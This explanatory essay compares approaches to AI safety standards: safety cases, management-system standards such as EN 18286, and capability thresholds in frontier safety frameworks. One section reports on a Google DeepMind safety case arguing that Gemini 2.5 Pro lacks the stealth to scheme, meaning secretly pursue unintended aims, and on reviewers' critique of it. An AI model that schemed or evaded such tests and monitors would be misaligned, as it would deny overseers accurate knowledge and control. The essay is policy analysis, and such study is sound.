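| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks at most 1 in 100 urgent messages as routine | It mislabelled 4 of last year's 1,000 urgent messages | Patients may describe their symptoms differently this year, or the supplier may change the model |
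| The nurse catches at least 9 in 10 of these mistakes | In a week's trial, nurses found 192 of 200 urgent messages that the clinic had hidden among the routine ones | Nurses may become less alert after the trial, and messages that fool the model may also fool a nurse |

The clinic also assumes that patients write in English and that a nurse is always on duty.

The nurse's check is the weakest step. During the trial, about one in six messages in the routine pile was a planted mistake. In normal use, the model would make at most 10 mistakes a year, or about one for every 5,000 routine messages. Finding mistakes all day keeps a nurse alert, but a nurse who finds fewer than one a month may start to skim. If the nurse catches only half of the model's mistakes, up to five urgent messages a year will wait too long, even though every figure in the evidence column is correct.

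A critical reader could find this flaw without knowing how the model works. The clinic could respond by continuing to hide a few test messages after the trial, rarely enough to resemble normal use.

### UL 4600

No committee could list everything a self-driving car might meet on the road, so UL, an American organisation known for product safety standards, based its standard on an argument for safety rather than a checklist. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), or UL 4600, covers products that move and operate without human supervision, including driverless cars and light drones. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

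The first edition ran to 281 pages and included long lists of topics for the developer to consider, such as the effects of misleading sensor data, biased training data and imprecise simulations. In one scenario, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, several injured people at the exits of a building call driverless cars to take them for urgent care. A developer whose cars can't handle such a situation has to rule it out explicitly in the safety case. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and design teams are expected to add other hazards. The standard's scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

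UL 4600 sets no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk and does not require any particular technology, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. A fixed test would suit some vehicles better than others and might soon be out of date. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, cites this flexibility in answer to the objection that it is too early for a standard. A developer can change the design and revise the argument, and UL expects to update the standard every year or two.

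Because of this flexibility, two companies could both meet UL 4600 while accepting very different risks. The standard requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the developer and mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The company doesn't have to publish the case, so the public might learn that it has met the standard without being able to read its argument.

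### Safety cases for frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, set up a research agenda on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since published templates and outlines, including one for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with dangerous cyberattacks. These show what a safety case might look like, but they are not approvals of particular products.

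Google DeepMind has made the most explicit commitment to safety cases of any developer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one once a model reaches a "critical capability level", an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model to outsiders. These requirements also apply to high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research, but for misuse risks, such as help with weapons, they apply only to outside release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

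Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the Risk Reports the company publishes. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

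Google DeepMind has also published a full argument that one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

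Six outside reviewers, including Bloomfield, spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise the case's clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it. However, they could not establish what the company meant by "severe harm", or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini or was only a research exercise.

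The reviewers also disputed a premise of the argument, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, and nobody had to be stealthy for this to happen. Their other example, a 2012 coding error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital a little over $460 million, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a model with access to an important system might need to get past ordinary checks only once to cause severe harm.

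Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. This is the same kind of gap as in the clinic's case.

### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system must do, and look for hazards. They then write safety requirements, check that these deal with the hazards, specify the design, and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. The safety case comes last and justifies all the earlier work.

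According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements; the errors were in the requirements themselves. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, in which the engineers had not properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An AI company could likewise run excellent tests and still miss the danger because it never identified the right hazard.

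General-purpose models make this harder. The developer doesn't know every setting in which customers will use the model, so it can't complete the early steps alone. Its engineers also can't verify the model as they would ordinary software, so they have to rely on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that current tests, such as red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), provide "very low confidence". They suggest analysing representative uses in detail and surrounding the model with simpler safeguards that engineers can verify.

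Feakins and colleagues at the University of York make a different complaint. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Most AI cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not find a dangerous ability. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe based partly on tests and partly on the decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues therefore want AI developers to start the safety case before training and continue it until they retire the model. The case might explain how the developer changed the training to limit how much the model could help a weapons programme.

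A developer should have to explain its design decisions, but those decisions are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft. Aerospace engineers can often calculate how a thicker part will affect the chance of failure. AI developers usually have to train a model and test it to find out what a change in training did, so their argument for a design decision still depends on test results.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risk throughout development. That describes a safety case written by people who want to find problems, which a company with a product to release may not want to do.

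### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had failed to prevent an avoidable accident. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

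In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the Nimrod safety case had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It had not addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel could reach hot pipes. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. The contractors handed it over, and officials signed it off, during a PowerPoint presentation.

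Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them set out to argue that equipment was safe, instead of asking how it might be unsafe, so the cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Auditors checked compliance with the procedure but paid little attention to whether the argument was sound. Some GSN charts were yards long, and he warned that complexity can give readers false comfort.

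He still called safety cases "invaluable" and blamed how people had used them. I think the method is also at fault, because the freedom that lets a developer argue for an unusual design also lets it argue for a bad one. A simple rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could leak onto hot pipes might have saved the Nimrod, whatever its engineers assumed. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a new model as safe because its predecessors had not caused a disaster.

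Standard formats carry a related risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for AI safety cases, which would save work and make cases easier to compare. But Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases followed a repetitive format, and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. A template is useful only if its users still look for hazards it doesn't cover.

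### Making the argument harder to fake

Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases", a name meant to stop authors from assuming the equipment was safe. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who operated and maintained the equipment. The Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, but kept safety cases, and its aviation safety manual now has a chapter on the mistakes in the Nimrod case. For an AI system, Haddon-Cave's advice would mean involving the engineers who monitor it and the staff who use it, such as a nurse in the clinic, who would probably have been the first to spot the weakest step.

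Independent assessors are another remedy, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. Assessors also need time, access to the evidence and instructions to attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, which could narrow their thinking. The reviewers can then write a counter-case, arguing that the system is unsafe or that the evidence does not justify releasing it.

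A developer can also record doubts about its own safety case. Assurance 2.0 calls these doubts defeaters and keeps each one in the file, and the developer has to refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Later reviewers can see which objections the developer considered and how it answered them. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters in its Gemini case, but it neither estimated the risk they left nor explained why that risk was acceptable. A standard could require both the estimate and the explanation.

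Finally, a safety case has to change with the system. Google DeepMind's framework allows for updates after release and requires important ones to go back to the governance body. Barrett and colleagues would go further and have the developer say in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. The clinic could promise to stop using the model if nurses missed more than a tenth of the hidden test messages, or to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

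Keeping such a commitment depends on the people in charge, because someone has to plant the test messages, report bad results and have the authority to switch the model off. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues argue that the case for releasing an AI system that could cause severe harm needs evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it, as well as evidence about the product.

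## The view that standards should govern the organisation, not the system

Even a good safety case depends on the company behind it, so some people want standards to govern the company. They favour management-system standards, which cover how a firm works rather than how well its products perform.

The main argument for this approach is that such a standard would last. Developers release new AI models every few months, and a test written for one model may be too easy for the next. But every model needs people to take responsibility for releasing it, work out how it could cause harm, and notice if it does.

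Auditors could also start at once. ISO published the first edition of ISO 9001, its quality management standard, in 1987, so certifiers have decades of practice checking how companies work. An auditor who does not understand neural networks can still find that a company changed its model in March and did not test it until May.

The approach also leaves technical choices to the people who know the product best. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) uses the term "management-based regulation" for rules under which firms evaluate the risks of their own business and plan how to manage them. The paper puts almost all Western AI regulation so far, compulsory or voluntary, in this category.

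Developers of frontier models have duties of this kind too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the board oversees how the company handles the risks, managers deal with them day to day, a risk team supports and monitors the managers, and auditors check whether the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which safety teams need to run their tests.

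### From policy to correction

Management-system standards generally follow a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. Senior managers begin by writing a policy, deciding which products and departments the management system will cover, and naming the people responsible. Those people assess the risks, choose controls to reduce them, such as a test before every release, and set measurable objectives.

Staff then carry out the plan and keep records. Monitoring shows how the products behave in use. An internal auditor, who should not check their own work, compares the records with the requirements. Senior managers review the results and decide what to change.

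Auditors call the company's failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The company has to fix the immediate problem and also take corrective action, which the draft text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines as eliminating the cause and preventing a recurrence. For example, if engineers released a model without testing it, testing it afterwards only fixes that one mistake. The corrective action might be to change the release software so that it blocks any untested version.

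A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and examine a sample of the records. If they find a serious nonconformity, they withhold the certificate until the company has dealt with it. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter audit in each of the years between.

### Three documents for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" covers working out where an organisation will use a system and whom it might affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "Manage" covers deciding which to treat first and how. The framework lists 72 more specific outcomes under these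 functions. It is closer to a guideline than a standard, because it does not set a tolerable level of risk and NIST issues no certificate for following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements that an auditor can check. An organisation has to run a cycle of planning, checking and correction, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones it needs and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. This lets a bank that buys all its AI and a laboratory that trains its own models use the same standard.

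That freedom was a problem for the EU, because a standard that supports the AI Act cannot let a company choose its obligations from a list. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286:2026, for "providers", the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names.

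EN 18286 is the first completed standard written for the AI Act, and it took about three years from the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it are now presumed to conform with the parts of the Act it covers.

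| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Help an organisation manage AI risks | Govern how an organisation develops and uses AI | Keep each AI system in line with the AI Act |
| What an auditor examines | NIST offers no certification | The organisation's management system | The management system and the records for each AI system it covers |
| Choice of measures | Free | From a list, with reasons for omissions | Free only where the measures still meet every legal duty |
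| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | No | Yes, for the duty to have a quality management system and keep technical documents |

### What EN 18286 adds

In ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations, whereas in EN 18286 it means complying with the law, including protections for health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that satisfies its customers, the employers, but unlawfully discriminates against applicants is therefore of poor quality under EN 18286.

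Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) write in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* that a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already has much of the management structure it needs for EN 18286. They work for BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification. They judge that the two standards overlap most in leadership, planning and staff competence, and least in controls on individual products.

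*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS's guide to the 2025 draft, explains these product controls. For each AI system, the provider must translate the law into requirements that engineers can test, write a test plan, set the results that count as a pass, and keep written evidence. It must finish this before selling the system, and must also validate later changes, even minor ones.

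After the sale, the provider has to actively look for problems. It collects logs, complaints and feedback from the organisations that use the system, and sets thresholds that trigger corrective action. It also has to evaluate its suppliers, which matters for the many companies that build products on another firm's model.

The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities immediately, and at the latest within two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. It may send a provisional report first. The draft's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an AI system can cause one without injuring anybody.

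Most of this comes from Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an updated guide from the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025), the standard covers Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to prepare technical documents before sale and keep them up to date.

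Other standards are meant to cover the Act's requirements for risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore be presumed to have a proper procedure for testing accuracy, but not to have a system that is accurate enough.

### A hiring tool under audit

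CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names hiring as a high-risk use of AI. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends a shortlist. It builds the tool on a supplier's language model and applies for an EN 18286 certificate.

The auditor first checks that the hiring tool is among the products the management system covers, and then asks for its risk file. The company has identified a danger that the tool will favour men. It has decided that the share of women shortlisted must be at least 90 per cent of the share of men. In its test on 4,000 past applications, half from women, the tool chose 400 men and 370 women:

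(370 / 2,000) ÷ (400 / 2,000) = 92.5%

The tool passed, and the auditor finds the plan, the results and the name of the manager who approved the release. But the auditor also learns from the change log that the supplier updated its language model six weeks ago. The company has no test record for the new version, which is a nonconformity.

The company repeats the test. The tool still chooses 400 men but now only 300 women, so the ratio has fallen to 75 per cent. Engineers restore the old version that afternoon. They then find that their procedure classed suppliers' updates as routine maintenance, which needed no test. The company changes the procedure, and the auditor later confirms that staff are following it. The company must also find out what happened to people who applied during those six weeks. If the tool led to unlawful discrimination, the company must report a serious incident.

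A buyer who sees the certificate learns that the company has a working system for testing this tool, tracking changes and handling complaints, at least in the records the auditor sampled. The audit also found a fault. But the company chose the 90 per cent threshold itself, and a competitor that chose 70 per cent could have passed its own test with the faulty version. The buyer cannot learn from the certificate whether the tool picks good employees, or whether it will treat the buyer's applicants as it treated the 4,000 in the test.

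The buyer may never see a certificate, because the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor. Naderi and colleagues say that every provider of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment, but Smith and CMS both explain that the Act allows self-assessment.

### Whether certified firms do better

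The best evidence comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for occupational health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced, required companies to have certain procedures but set no limit on injuries. A certificate therefore did not guarantee a safe workplace.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ten certification bodies supplied the records, which covered just over 1,300 American certifications, according to the podcast episode *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. BSI says the research focused on roughly 300 certified sites.

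Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable sites. This is a selection effect, and a simple comparison would have wrongly credited the standard with it. The researchers therefore matched certified sites with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose injuries fell from 10 a year to 6 at the certified sites and from 10 to 7.5 at the others. The certified sites would have ended up 20 per cent lower than expected:

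1 − 6 / 7.5 = 20%

Their actual estimate was also 20 per cent for all cases of injury and illness, and 24 per cent for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties.

A Danish study published the same year contradicts this research, which BSI calls conclusive. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) followed 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems between 2010 and 2018, and 12,297 similar workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was almost the same, 15 per cent lower, three years after. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents as a whole.

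The companies may have made their improvements while preparing for the audit, a possibility Dyreborg and colleagues accept. In that case the standard helped, but too early for their comparison to detect. The companies that adopted the standard may also have been careful from the start. Both studies found that certified workplaces were safer on average, so there is better evidence that a certificate identifies safer firms than that it makes firms safer.

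The distinction matters more to a government than to a buyer. A buyer choosing between two suppliers wants the safer one and does not need to know how it became safer. But if a law required every firm to be certified, the careless ones would hold certificates too, and the public would gain only the improvement that certification itself causes. The American study suggests this improvement could be substantial, while the Danish study suggests it could be close to zero.

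Research on ISO 9001 also shows benefits, though mostly for the business. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. None of these outcomes shows whether the companies' products became safer.

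Nobody can yet run an equally good study for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old. American employers must record injuries in a standard form, but there is no comparable count of the harm AI products cause.

### A careful company with an unsafe product

A company can follow all its procedures and still release an unsafe system. Its managers may set a lenient threshold, as the hiring company's competitor did, or its engineers may never think of the most important hazard. An auditor can confirm that the engineers assessed the risks they identified, but may not know enough about the technology to notice one they missed.

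Average results are also weak evidence about rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The Baker panel, which examined safety at BP's American refineries afterwards, found that the company had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions. Even if a management standard cut everyday AI failures by a fifth, that would not show that it had made a catastrophe less likely.

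Supporters reply that management standards are a base for more specific ones. Naderi and colleagues describe EN 18286 as a hub that connects the separate European standards on risk, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, helped to develop EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) argues that the standard helps consumers because it turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. Other kinds of safety standard also need such processes. A limit on a system's failure rate can't be checked if nobody records the failures, and a safety case soon goes out of date if nobody reports changes to the system.

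This is a good reason to have management standards, but it also makes their value depend on the standards built on top of them. Where no cited standard covers a requirement, CEN's draft lets a provider use its own technical solution. Its example is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a method it developed itself, after studying the risks in depth. The maker has to document and justify the method. An auditor can check that it has done so, but has little to compare the method with if there is no agreed technical standard.

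## The view that safeguards should depend on what a model can do

Developers of frontier models have tried to supply some of the technical detail that an auditor would otherwise lack. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

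People who favour this approach accept that nobody can yet credibly quantify the risk from a frontier model, because any estimate depends too much on guesses about the attackers. But testers can examine whether the model would give an attacker competent help. If it wouldn't, the other unknowns hardly matter, and if it would, the developer has reason to add safeguards without waiting for a risk estimate or an attack.

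Thresholds also let people agree on a rule even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. One engineer may expect a model to cross a threshold next year and another in 20 years, but both can accept that the model will need strong safeguards when it does. A company can set the rule before it has a finished model and a launch date, when caution is easier. And the developer of a weak model doesn't have to pay for protections that only a dangerous one needs.

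### From a threat to a release decision

Under Anthropic's policy, whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026, the company names a threat, such as an attack with chemical or biological weapons, and then sets a threshold for it. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain them and use them to cause catastrophic damage.

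One test of what a model can do is an uplift trial, in which one group of novices works on a task with the model's help and another group works without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report mentions uplift trials on an earlier Anthropic model and tests of how well that model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

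Suppose 12 of 20 novices with the model write a workable plan, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly", so someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Testers also have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is.

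For this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. Separate models called classifiers screen for dangerous requests and answers, and trusted users can get exemptions. The company pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. It also protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

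The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They report the decision to the board and to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that future, more capable models would need. Anthropic now thinks such lists are too rigid, and its recommendations instead call for a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. The threshold therefore determines when a developer needs something like a safety case, but doesn't specify most of what that case must contain.

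### Three companies at a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about similar threats but commit themselves to different things.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, including two for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
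| Release to outsiders | Executives weigh the remaining risk against the benefits | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | An internal body must accept a safety case |
| Use inside the company | Planned monitoring of AI development at the research threshold | Security controls at High, and further safeguards during development at Critical | A safety case for high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research |

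OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High if it would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest of the three as written, because it applies even if the company never plans to release the model.

Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level of capability. This leaves a margin for error if its tests underestimate what the model can do. A developer that waits for a clear test result may have to build the safeguards in a hurry.

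In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, an upcoming model, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A threshold can prompt a company to disclose a danger early, even when tests are inconclusive.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

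The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. Anthropic worries that models could speed up the development of better models so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

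Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so progress is ninefold:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one would be:

9 × 9 = 81

Making researchers twice as productive might fall well short of this, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

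In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

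On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the research.

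Acting on a forecast makes sense here because, by the time a test shows that progress has sped up, the company has already done the research that caused it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or the models. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should be able to argue that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if its rivals don't.

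### What the frameworks leave out

METR found in December 2025 that twelve companies had published such policies. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Nine described conditions for halting deployment, and eight described conditions for halting development.

Only seven policies committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Magic and xAI set thresholds without this commitment, so either company could place a model below a threshold by testing it badly. METR's figures show only whether a policy contains a given commitment, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

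*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, used 65 weighted criteria to score the same twelve companies' policies against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

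| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks nobody had yet identified, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They had few concrete safeguards against losing control of a model and mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies had no role for internal auditors. Many policies said that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing, which makes it hard to tell whether the company has broken a commitment.

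These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. The researchers also had to use their own judgement, and their criteria follow a framework by Siméon Campos, who worked on the study. Critics could reasonably dispute whether a policy deserves 18 or 25 per cent, but they would find it harder to explain away the missing auditors.

Ziosi and colleagues sort such gaps by cause. Some persist because scientists disagree, some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and others because companies have not done what everyone agrees they should. A company with no internal audit could readily adopt the kind banks use, but one with no measurable limit on risk has a better excuse, because experts do not agree on how to measure the risk.

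Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, predate frontier AI or mainly address narrower systems. This helps explain why developers wrote their own policies. But most organisations still do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and they can't set thresholds for threats they haven't considered.

### The EU's code of practice

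The European Union has turned much of this approach into a shared set of commitments. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with those duties.

A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. For each model, it must identify and analyse the severe risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It must also report on the model to the AI Office, protect the weights and report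 serious incidents.

The code's rule on thresholds, which METR quotes, requires measurable tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so developers have to define the next threshold before a model reaches it.

Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They began in September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline. The process still took only nine months, compared with three years for EN 18286.

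The experts could work quickly partly because they could borrow from frameworks that companies had already published. They also left the hardest decisions to the companies, which choose their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore test the same ability and set different limits. The main improvement over a purely voluntary policy is that the AI Office can read and challenge the companies' reasoning.

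### Risk compared with what?

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold may still argue for releasing it because its marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools and information people already have. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if a search engine already finds them.

Transport engineers also judge new systems by comparison. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a French principle called GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as equivalent existing ones. For example, if the trains on a metro line kill two passengers per billion journeys, the driverless trains that replace them must not kill passengers at a higher rate.

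GAMAB works well for trains because the public already accepts the old trains, their accident record provides a baseline, and the new trains replace them. A new AI model usually adds to the models already in use, and the rival model it is compared with may be only weeks old, with no safety record that anyone has accepted.

Some AI thresholds compare the help a model gives with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A developer therefore can't count a model as harmless just because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

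The conditions for release can still depend on what rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announced the change, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

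Small increases can add up if everyone measures from the latest release. Suppose experts expect 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and a developer may release a model if it raises that number by no more than 5 per cent. The first release takes the number to 105. The second developer measures from 105, so it can go to about 110. After four developers have each released three models, the expected number could be:

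100 × 1.05¹² ≈ 180

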